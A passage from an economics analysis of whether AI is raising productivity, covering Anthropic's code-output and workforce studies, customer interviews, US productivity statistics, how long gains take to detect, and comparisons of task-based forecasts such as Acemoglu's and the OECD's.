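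The elasticity matters surprisingly little:

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

When the elasticity is low, extra code adds little without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. Total code can then rise eightfold only if each hour of coding produces far more. When the elasticity is high, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel, partly because the eightfold rise happens to be close to the increase at which they offset each other best, about 7.4 times.

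#### Code and other work in fixed proportions

The calculation fails when the elasticity is zero. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, and each hour's worth of code needs an hour of other work to be useful. If coding became instantaneous, she could spend all 40 hours on the other work and double her research. She could then use twice as much code as before, but no more. Useful code could rise eightfold only if the other work had originally taken at most an eighth of her time.

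Kwa concludes that code and other work can't be in fixed proportions, since code output rose by much more than 2x. But output could have risen that much even with fixed proportions if most of the code is surplus. In that case, if the researcher keeps coding for 20 hours a week at eight times the speed, she produces eight times as much code but the same amount of research. Kwa's conclusion therefore depends on researchers using their time well. One reader similarly objected that someone who is sure that code can't easily replace other work could infer from the 8x figure that researchers are dividing their time badly.

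#### Longer code and less useful code

Kwa lowers his estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x if AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. He also considers the possibility that AI makes code wordier. Among ten developers in METR's 2025 trial, finished tasks contained 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when AI was allowed. If AI makes code 1.8 times as long, which is Kwa's rough central value, Anthropic's real increase in code would be 4.4x, and the gain in research would be 1.8x to 2.1x.

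He doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output has more than tripled since. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5x. If AI also made all other research work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate of 2.8x would rise to 3.2x.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. He argues that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x. Kwa's formula would then give a gain of 1.6x, or 1.5x to 1.7x for elasticities from 0.5 to 2.

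Readers pointed out that much of the new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which can earn money without advancing research. Staff may also write more code because the company tracks and publicizes how much they write. One developer who works with agents said his team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Another reader proposed testing whether AI code is wordier than human code by having an AI model delete as many lines as possible from samples of each, without changing what the programs do, and comparing how much is left.

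Research at an AI company also needs computing power, which faster researchers don't supply. Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' output if computing power stays the same. The overall gain is then much smaller than the growth in code:

| Stage | Kwa's basic estimate | With Rush's discount |
|---|---|---|
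| Lines of code | 8x | 8x |
| Code of the old length and value | 8x | 2.5x |
| Researcher output | 2.8x | 1.6x |
| Speed of research | 1.8x | 1.3x |

Both columns are compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI had sped up its progress by well under a factor of two. The company has not published how it reached that conclusion.

### Anthropic's study of its workforce

The October 2026 study by Wilmers and colleagues uses Anthropic's internal records to compare employees' output before and after they adopted agents. Its headline figure is six agent hours for every employee hour, and among research staff the ratio was 19 to 1. These ratios measure activity rather than output. Park (2026) explains in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, that the calculation adds up the hours of all subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of a job. Ten subagents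 that each run for an hour therefore count as ten hours, even if one person could have done their work in 20 minutes.

The study also tracks completed work in six jobs, including contracts, sales and invoices. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) per person as in December 2025. Sales representatives closed more deals and legal staff processed more contracts. But the company tripled in size within a year and its revenue rose sharply, so some of these increases would probably have occurred without AI. For example, sales representatives can close deals more easily when customers are already asking for the product.

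Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted AI agents with 74 who did not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions, and compared each engineer's output before and after adoption with other engineers' output in the same months. Adopters added substantially more code after adoption.

Comparing the change in adopters' output with the change in non-adopters' output is better evidence than a company-wide trend because it removes growth that affected everyone equally. It also removes lasting differences between people, such as skill. But the employees chose when to adopt. An engineer may begin using agents in the same month as starting a large new project, which would have led them to write more code anyway. Non-adopters may also have written less because they had to review the adopters' code, which would make the gap look too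 large.

The extra code doesn't seem to have been unusually faulty. Wilmers and colleagues compared code people wrote themselves with code agents wrote for the same people, in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often people later deleted or reversed it. This answers the common objection that counting code ignores faults, but it doesn't show that the code was worth writing, since people may leave a dashboard in place even if nobody uses it.

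### Human attention as the limit

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. If people took as long as before to respond, even instantaneous agents would shorten the average session by only 20 percent, a 1.25x speed-up. However, an idle agent does little harm if the employee is busy with another one. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

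The amount of output is a more serious constraint. At 250 words a minute, reading everything an employee's agents produce in a week would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Engineers must therefore leave most of the output unread and rely on tests, summaries or other agents to catch mistakes.

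Managing agents has become a larger part of the job. The share of employees' Claude sessions spent on planning for agents, reviewing them and monitoring them rose from 10 to 22 percent. The median employee also spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of this increase comes from the company's growth and from hiring in nontechnical roles, but meeting time also rose by 16 percent among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

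### Independent evidence on software output

Code review limits output at many other companies too. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analyzed 300 million work events at 718 firms, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

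Limited review time can reduce or erase the gain in output from faster coding. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week, each change takes an hour to review, and reviewers have 25 hours. If AI doubles the number of changes to 40, the reviewers can approve only 25, so finished output rises by 25 percent. If AI-written changes also take 15 minutes longer to review, the team finishes 20, the same as before. A usage log would show a twofold speed-up in coding in both cases.

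Microsoft's figures are also far below Anthropic's. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* covers tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers during the company's early-2026 rollout of Claude Code and a similar GitHub tool. Adopters merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted throughout the four-month study. This figure is only loosely comparable to Anthropic's 8x, because Microsoft's engineers presumably already had older AI tools, whereas Anthropic's baseline is mostly from before such tools were common. Pull requests also vary in size and value.

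Revenue is a closer measure of economic output than any count of code. According to Park, Anthropic's inflation-adjusted revenue per employee is two to four times that of Google in 2003 and Meta in 2009, when those companies were also five years old. But this is Anthropic's own comparison, and revenue per employee is a weak test of whether AI makes employees productive. Anthropic sells AI, so its revenue rises when other companies use more of it, even if its own staff work no faster. Revenue also doesn't subtract the cost of the large amount of computing power Anthropic has to buy to serve those customers.

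### What 58 customer companies reported

Anthropic's own work is unusual, so its interviews with customers help show what happens elsewhere. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, ranging from new AI companies to law firms, trucking companies and century-old manufacturers. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to be a representative sample.

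Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that 55 percent of AI uses raised a company's output, 19 percent cut its costs and 7 percent directly benefited employees. Huxiu describes these as shares of the uses with a clear benefit, but they add up to only 81 percent. The remaining 19 percent are probably uses with no confirmed benefit. The confirmed benefits are based on what people said in interviews, and the percentages don't show how much each use raised output.

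Some of the examples show how people can save real time without raising output. One executive found that employees were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. This makes the employees better off but doesn't increase what their companies produce. Other interviewees complained of "Claude grenades", long AI-written documents that heavy users send to colleagues. The sender spends a few seconds on the document, and the recipients have to work out what it means. An estimate based on usage logs would count a large time saving for the sender and leave out the recipients' time.

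Savings often came from slower hiring. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who left. Nine companies also cut back on outsourcing, according to Huxiu. These changes can raise output per hour without visibly raising total output, but they are hard to verify because nobody can observe how many people a company would have hired without AI.

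### Gains from reorganizing work

Companies said that their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around it. Neely describes a company that deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent. Giving each reviewer a chatbot would have made individual checks faster but left the process unchanged. Another company decided it no longer needed junior analysts to query its databases, because executives could do it themselves with AI.

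Changes like these could mean that log estimates are too low. When an executive gets an answer directly, the company saves the time spent explaining the request to an analyst, waiting for the result and asking for corrections. An AI judge that estimates how long a professional would need to write the query would miss those savings. But junior analysts learn to question results by writing queries and defending them. If they do less of this, the company may later have too few people who can spot a misleading answer.

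The interviews can't establish that reorganization caused the larger gains. Managers may reorganize only around uses that have already proved valuable, and companies whose attempts failed may have been less willing to talk about them. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing similar teams that receive the same AI tools at the same time, where only some teams also redesign their jobs.

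### Early examples or exceptions

Anthropic wrote both company studies, chose the customers it interviewed and sells the product being studied. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of the workforce study, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), and the newspaper noted that Anthropic could list its shares as soon as November. Outsiders can't check the results, because Anthropic published only aggregate figures. Still, it has published information that doesn't help its sales, including its caveat about the 8x figure and the small share of uses that benefited employees.

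Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. The case for this is strongest for the problems Anthropic has run into. Chen and Stratton found code review bottlenecks at hundreds of firms with no special connection to Anthropic, which suggests that checking AI's work will limit output elsewhere as use grows.

The size of Anthropic's gains is much less likely to carry over to other companies. Its staff work mainly on software and research, have early access to new models, and know more about AI than most people. The company is also growing so fast that it can immediately use almost any hour an employee saves. A firm with steady sales has less use for that time, so it may benefit by hiring fewer people instead. The economy then produces more only if the people it doesn't hire find productive work elsewhere.

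Even a large, genuine gain at one company can add little to national output. If AI helps a sales representative win ten customers from a rival that sells much the same product, her company's revenue per employee rises and the rival's falls. Studies of individual companies count her company's gain but usually miss the rival's loss.

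## What national productivity statistics can detect

National statistics cover work that never appears in a usage log, and when one firm gains at a rival's expense, they count the loss as well as the gain. But US productivity growth varies so much from year to year that even an extra percentage point of annual growth could take well over a decade to show up clearly.

### The latest figures

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). It was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first put the quarterly rate at 3.6 percent, and revisions of this size are common:

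| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

An annual rate multiplies one quarter's growth, and any error in it, by about four. The 1.3-point revision for the latest quarter raised growth over the whole year only from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. A single quarter can also be strong for reasons unrelated to technology. Using the first GDP estimate, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) attributed most of the pickup to inventories, goods that firms had made but not yet sold.

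The March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put average productivity growth since the end of 2019 at 2.2 percent a year. That is well above the 1.5 percent average between 2007 and 2019 but the same as the average since 1947. Recent growth therefore looks unusual only when compared with the slow years before the pandemic.

Total factor productivity, which also accounts for capital, has been much weaker. It grew by 1.1 percent over the four quarters to the second quarter of 2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*. After an adjustment for utilization, meaning how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, it fell by 0.4 percent. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compares longer periods:

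| Period | Labor productivity growth per year | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Labor productivity growth has risen by one percentage point since 2023, but growth in total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for only 0.2 points of that. Time saved by AI should appear mainly in TFP. By Anthropic's conversion, 0.2 points of TFP growth would correspond to about 0.3 points of labor productivity growth. Most of the remaining rise came from more capital per worker and higher utilization.

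The gap in productivity growth between the US and Europe is weak evidence about AI's effect. Output per hour has grown much more slowly in the euro area and the UK than in the US since the pandemic, but the gap opened before many people used generative AI.

### How statisticians measure output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes business output from the GDP accounts and most of its data on hours from a monthly survey of employers. It subtracts paid leave from those hours and adds an estimate of off-the-clock work from a survey of households. An error in output or hours can look like a change in productivity.

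The bureau also corrects its payroll figures once a year against fuller records. The correction in early 2026 lowered the estimates of hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The output estimates did not change, so estimated productivity growth for 2024 rose from 2.8 to 3.0 percent.

In *Q1 2026*, a review of US productivity data, Fleming (2026) warns that the correction may itself be biased. Many employers include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they report to the survey but omit them from the unemployment-insurance reports that the bureau uses as its benchmark. If employers are omitting more workers from those reports than they used to, the corrected hours will be too low and productivity growth will look too high.

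Changes in the mix of workers can have a similar effect, because the bureau counts an hour of a trainee's work the same as an hour of an expert's. Suppose a firm has five experienced workers who each produce $60 an hour and five trainees who each produce $30. If two trainees leave and the firm doesn't replace them, average output rises from $45 to $48.75 an hour, or 8 percent, although nobody has become more productive. US payrolls grew by only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026, and such slow hiring may be making the workforce more experienced on average. The San Francisco Fed's TFP series adjusts for such changes.

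The business cycle adds more noise, because firms adjust staffing more slowly than their sales change. In 2022, hours rose by 4.0 percent and output by only 2.5 percent, so productivity fell by 1.5 percent, though technology had probably not gotten worse. In 2024, output rose by 2.9 percent with almost no increase in hours, but technology need not have improved much.

Output figures miss some of AI's benefits. If someone writes a simple will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, measured output falls even though the person still has a will. Improvements in quality are also hard to measure. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features. If statisticians count price increases that reflect better quality as inflation, they will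 underestimate output growth.

Productivity gains in software that companies write for themselves are especially hard to detect, because statisticians value this software mainly by what it costs to produce. If a bank's programmers write twice as many useful programs for the same pay, recorded software output may hardly change. The gain would then appear in the statistics only if the programs helped the bank produce more of what it sells. Software developers account for almost a fifth of Anthropic's estimated national gain, so the statistics could miss a good part of that gain at first.

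### How many years it takes to detect a gain

Suppose AI adds the same amount to productivity growth every year. The longer this continues, the easier it is to distinguish from chance, because good and bad years average out. The number of years needed is

n = (2.8 × σ ÷ δ)²

where δ is the extra growth in percentage points a year and σ is the standard deviation of annual growth, which measures how far a typical year is from the average. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

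From 2021 to 2025, annual growth was 2.1, −1.5, 2.0, 3.0 and 2.2 percent, which gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Those years include the recovery from the pandemic, so 1.5 points is a more reasonable value for the postwar period as a whole. The table also includes a calmer economy:

| Extra growth per year | Standard deviation of 1.0 | Standard deviation of 1.5 | Standard deviation of 1.8 |
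|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | About 200 years | About 440 years | About 640 years |
| 1.0 point | 8 years | 18 years | 26 years |
| 3.0 points | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

National statistics would therefore reveal an extra 3 points of growth quickly, but they can't detect 0.2 points within any useful period. Anthropic's revised estimate of about 1.0 point falls in between. Detecting that gain reliably would take 18 years, but it lasts only ten, and the chance of detecting it by then would be only 56 percent.

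The original gain of 1.8 points a year would take six years to detect if it arrived steadily. If adoption starts slowly, as in the earlier example, the gain would total 3.6 points over the first four years. Random variation typically moves the four-year total by about 3 points, so a forecaster would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting the gain by then.

These calculations assume that each year's variation is independent of the last and that nothing else changes the trend. They also assume that the forecaster knows exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which is very generous. If the forecaster has to estimate that rate from 15 earlier years, the estimate is too uncertain for any number of later years to give an 80 percent chance of detecting an extra 1.0 point. With 30 earlier years, reaching that chance would take 43 later years. A longer history also mixes periods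 with different underlying growth, such as the fast years around 2000 and the slow ones that followed.

The recent data are weak evidence on whether productivity growth has risen by 1.0 percentage point, and whether they favor an increase depends on the baseline. Growth averaged 2.4 percent from 2023 to 2025, after revisions. If it would otherwise have been 1.5 percent, as in the previous business cycle, the data are 1.6 times as likely under an extra 1.0 point of growth as under no change. With a baseline of 2.2 percent, the long-run average, they are 1.6 times as likely under no change as under the extra point.

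A more elaborate test also gave mixed results. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model in which the economy switches between long periods of high and low growth. With data through the end of 2025, the model estimated the probability of a high-growth period at 57 percent based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on total factor productivity (TFP).

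The weak TFP result doesn't rule out a boom. With data only up to 1997, when the 1990s boom was already under way, the model's results were also uncertain, and labor productivity again gave the more optimistic signal. But this is a single precedent, and it's easy to pick out in retrospect.

### The dispute over an early take-off

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in a February 2026 *Financial Times* article that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. He cited revised data showing that the US added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from an earlier figure of 584,000 (Fortune, 2026). The economy kept growing, so output per worker must have risen. He estimated 2025 productivity growth at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4 percent, according to The Decoder, which also notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

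He attributes the timing to the productivity J-curve. When companies adopt a major technology, they first spend time redesigning processes and training people. Statisticians count those hours as work but don't count the improved processes as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises.

Suppose a firm produces 100 units in 100 hours. It then spends 5 of every 100 hours reorganizing around AI, and output drops to 95 units. After the reorganization, it produces 110 units in 100 hours. Measured productivity first falls by 5 percent and then rises by 16 percent, although the real improvement is 10 percent. The J-curve therefore makes a technology look too weak early on and too strong later. Brynjolfsson, quoted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, says the US is now moving from the investment phase into a "harvest phase".

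Later data weakened the evidence Brynjolfsson used. The downward revision of about 400,000 jobs is a quarter of a percent of US payroll employment, so it can explain only about a quarter of a percentage point of productivity growth. He also cited GDP growth of 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported a later estimate of 1.5 percent for business output growth in that quarter. The same release cut the estimate of 2025 productivity growth to 2.1 percent. The strong third quarter of 2026 makes his case look better again, though those data could also be revised.

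The J-curve is also hard to test with national data. It allows for flat productivity while firms invest and rising productivity afterward, so almost any path is consistent with it. Torsten Slok, an economist quoted by Fortune, says AI may have a J-curve, but he sees no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation data, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the technology giants. A better test would measure how many hours firms spend on reorganizing and training, then check whether productivity growth slows first and speeds up later at the firms that spent the most hours.

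Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) describes a bet on productivity growth between Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, an economist who is more pessimistic about it. Brynjolfsson wins if growth averages more than 1.8 percent a year in the 2020s. It has averaged about 2.2 percent so far, so he would win even if it slowed to about 1 percent for the rest of the decade. But the average includes almost three years before ChatGPT came out, so a win wouldn't show that AI caused the growth.

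The sceptics' strongest argument is about timing. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup in productivity mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI has had little effect on the national figures so far. Goldman Sachs likewise found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole economy, although it found gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

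In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) calls the signs of AI-driven productivity gains "debatable and not large", but he believes a small increase has begun. Surveys of workers also suggest a small gain, with the share of work hours saved by AI rising by about half a percentage point a year. If people turned all of that time into output, AI could explain about half of the productivity pickup since 2023. The true share is probably smaller, because people spend some of the saved time on less valuable work.

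### Growth from building data centers

AI can also raise GDP without making anyone who uses it more productive, because companies spend so much on building it. According to Furman's figures, spending on data centers and their equipment has reached about 2.5 percent of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that AI investment will average about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than went to the railroads.

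Most of this spending doesn't add to US output. If a cloud company imports $100 million of servers, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports. Furman assumes that companies import 75 percent of the additional equipment and construction. He then used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to simulate the economy with and without the boom:

| Effect by the third quarter of 2026 | Data centers alone | With the stock market boom |
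|---|---|---|
| Level of GDP | 0.3% higher | 0.6% higher |
| Unemployment rate | 0.1 points lower | 0.3 points lower |

The spending began to accelerate in mid-2024, so the 0.3 percent amounts to a little over 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Some of that growth came from extra hours of work, which raise GDP but not output per hour. Construction spending therefore explains very little of the full percentage-point pickup in labor productivity growth. The simulation leaves out any gains from using the finished data centers.

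The boom could also raise measured labor productivity by keeping firms busy. The Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, sees AI mainly as a source of extra demand for now (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). When demand is high, firms get more out of the workers and machines they already have, but this gain ends when demand weakens. The San Francisco Fed's utilization measure rose at annual rates of 2.3 and 1.9 percent in the first two quarters of 2026, which is why adjusted TFP fell while labor productivity rose.

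Finished data centers also count as capital, so they can raise labor productivity by giving the economy more equipment per worker. But business use of AI raises national output only if the buyer benefits from it. If a US firm pays $10 million for AI services that bring it no benefit, the seller's output rises by $10 million and the buyer's contribution to GDP falls by the same amount.

### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

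AI's effect should be easier to detect by comparing industries than from the national total. Suppose AI makes 30 percent of an industry's work five times as fast over ten years. Under Anthropic's formula, that industry would grow an extra 4.8 percentage points a year. Even if the industry's annual growth had a standard deviation of 3 points, twice the national figure used above, about three years of data would be enough to detect the gain.

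Li compared each industry's contribution to national productivity growth in 2024–2025 with its contribution in 2006–2019. Census surveys show the most AI use in professional services, information, finance and education. The contribution from professional services increased more than that from any other industry, but the contributions from the other three did not increase.

This only partly fits the logs, where software work is the largest category. The information industry includes software publishers, so a large gain from AI coding should have appeared there. But official statistics count many firms that write custom software as professional services, along with law, accounting and consulting firms. So the rise in professional services could include gains from AI coding or come entirely from something else. Education is a poor test because the business-sector figures leave out public schools.

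Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, found more support for an effect. The US accounts have no separate entry for AI, so they estimated its spread across industries indirectly. Their main model linked AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but the results were less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. This could be because the alternative dates were wrong and hid a real effect, or because the dates in the main model produced a false one.

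Industries that adopt AI early differ in other ways too. Fleming cites research showing that half of the technology companies in the S&P 500 had deeply integrated AI by 2025, compared with fewer than 6 percent of the others. But 15 percent of the technology companies had already done so in 2021, before generative AI was widely available. They may have been growing faster for years. Manufacturing productivity, by contrast, had barely grown since 2007, so low AI use may not explain why it grew at an annual rate of just 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

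Company executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) expected larger gains ahead, especially in high-skill services and finance, which are roughly where the logs show heavy use. The measured gains were smaller than those executives perceived and seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from cutting costs. An AI judge that estimates minutes saved would miss much of the benefit from a new product.

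Occupations would match the logs better than industries, but official statistics don't record output by occupation. Nobody can separate out the part of a law firm's revenue that its paralegals produced, for example. Researchers can instead compare pay and employment across occupations, as the Danish study did, but pay may understate any productivity gain because workers may receive only part of it.

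### What flat or rising growth would mean for the logs

National productivity growth could stay flat even if the time savings in the logs are real. The savings may apply to too little of the economy's work, or AI may be offsetting a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), the National Academies expected small effects at first because adoption was low and companies still needed to make other investments to benefit from AI.

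If nearly everyone were using AI for the tasks in Anthropic's sample and productivity growth had stayed at 1.5 percent for several years, the national estimate of an extra 1.8 percentage points a year would be very hard to defend. The error could still be in any step between the minutes saved and the growth rate.

A rise in growth would be just as hard to link to the estimates from the logs. It could have other causes, and very different time savings can produce the same national figure. A fivefold speed-up on 2.8 percent of working time and a 1.5x speed-up on 11 percent both add about 0.45 percentage points a year to growth over a decade. The AI judge's estimate of a fivefold speed-up would be right in the first case and more than three times too high in the second.

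## What forecasters can do with these estimates

Economists were forecasting AI's effect on growth from savings on individual tasks before Anthropic applied the method to usage logs. Their forecasts use nearly the same formula, so forecasters can compare the inputs one by one and see which ones make the results differ.

### One formula with different inputs

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI would add to TFP over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write his method as a product of four terms:

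TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those for which AI is worth its cost × labor cost saved per task × labor's share of costs

Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying four numbers: the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9 percent), the share of those tasks that would be profitable to automate within ten years (23 percent), the average saving in labor costs (27 percent) and labor's share of total costs (57 percent). The result is a gain of 0.7 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel used 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent for the same inputs and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times as much.

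Most of that difference comes from how much work AI affects, which is 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's calculation and 30 percent in Aghion and Bunel's. Acemoglu took his 19.9 percent from ratings of individual tasks, while their 60 percent comes from a study that rated the abilities that jobs require. His 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision and is the share of vision tasks for which AI was worth its cost at current prices. Aghion and Bunel object that prices will fall. If computing costs drop by 22 percent a year, that share rises to about 50 percent within ten years.

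Economists at the OECD make a similar calculation for each industry, multiplying the gain per task by the share of tasks exposed to AI and the share of firms that adopt it. In the main scenarios of Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Miracle or Myth* (2024), AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. Their 2025 slides on the paper list the inputs, which include a 30 percent gain per task and adoption of 23 or 40 percent. An industry in which AI can help with half of the tasks would therefore gain 3.5 or 6 percent over the decade.

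| Forecast | Share of work affected | Gain on that work | Labor's share | Extra TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 40% | 0.57 | 0.68 points |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Varies by industry | 30% | Not applied | 0.25–0.6 points |
| Anthropic (original estimate) | About 11% | 80% time saving, or 1.61 in logs | 0.64 | 1.1 points |

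The OECD economists leave out labor's share because they assume that finishing a task sooner also frees up capital, such as computers and office space. They also allow for an industry's share of the economy shrinking as its products get cheaper, which a formula with fixed weights doesn't account for. US makers of computers and electronics raised their total factor productivity by around 800 percent between 1995 and 2007, but their share of the economy fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent.

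Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points a year assumes universal adoption. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) project that 30 to about 60 percent of US firms will use AI in their core business by 2034, depending on whether it spreads like electricity, computers or mobile phones. They estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points to annual US labor productivity growth. Applying their adoption rates to Anthropic's estimate gives 0.5 to 1.1 points, which is within the OECD range. But this agreement is weak support for the log-based estimate, because the OECD figure comes from much smaller gains on much more work.

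Forecasts that don't use time savings are a more independent check. Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with earlier technologies, and estimate 0.8 points a year if AI resembles the US computer boom and 1.3 if it resembles electrification in Europe. The economist Jonathan Haskel's research, described in MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, extrapolates from investment in software, data and other intangible assets to get as much as 1 point a year for the US and about 0.3 for Europe. These methods avoid the problems of AI judges, but they assume that AI will affect the economy much as earlier technologies did.

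### Why Anthropic's figure is so much higher than Acemoglu's

Anthropic's original TFP figure is about 16 times Acemoglu's, mostly because the estimated gain per task is six times as large. The amount of work AI affects is also 2.4 times as large, and labor's share is slightly higher.

Part of the sixfold difference comes from the choice of units. An 80 percent saving is three times a 27 percent saving, but Anthropic converts its 80 percent to a log gain of 1.61, which doubles the difference. If Anthropic had entered 0.80 directly, as Acemoglu entered 0.27, its TFP figure would have been about 0.6 points a year instead of 1.1. The choice of units is also an assumption about bottlenecks. Taking the logarithm is correct in the Cobb–Douglas case, while entering the percentage gives nearly the same result, for savings this large, as assuming that the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions.

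*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how much a forecast can depend on whether the same improvement is entered as a productivity gain, a log gain or a time saving. It reports experiments in which AI made workers 1.81 times as productive and each year of model progress cut task times by a further 8 percent. Extrapolating to the middle of the decade gives a productivity gain of 175 percent. The paper multiplies this by Acemoglu's 19.9 and 57 percent, but omits his 23 percent for tasks where AI is worth its cost, and gets about 2 percentage points a year. Using the log gain instead would give 1.1 points, and using the time saving of 64 percent would give 0.7.

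### Which input matters most

The next table shows estimates for several levels of task coverage, using speed-ups from experiments instead of the logs. It uses Anthropic's formula, so the figures are percentage points of labor productivity growth per year for ten years, assuming universal adoption.

| Gain on affected work | 5% of working time | 11% | 20% | 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% more output (customer support) | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
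| 26% more output (early Copilot trials) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 40% time saving (writing) | 0.26 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 56% time saving (simple coding task) | 0.41 | 0.90 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 80% time saving (Claude conversations) | 0.80 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

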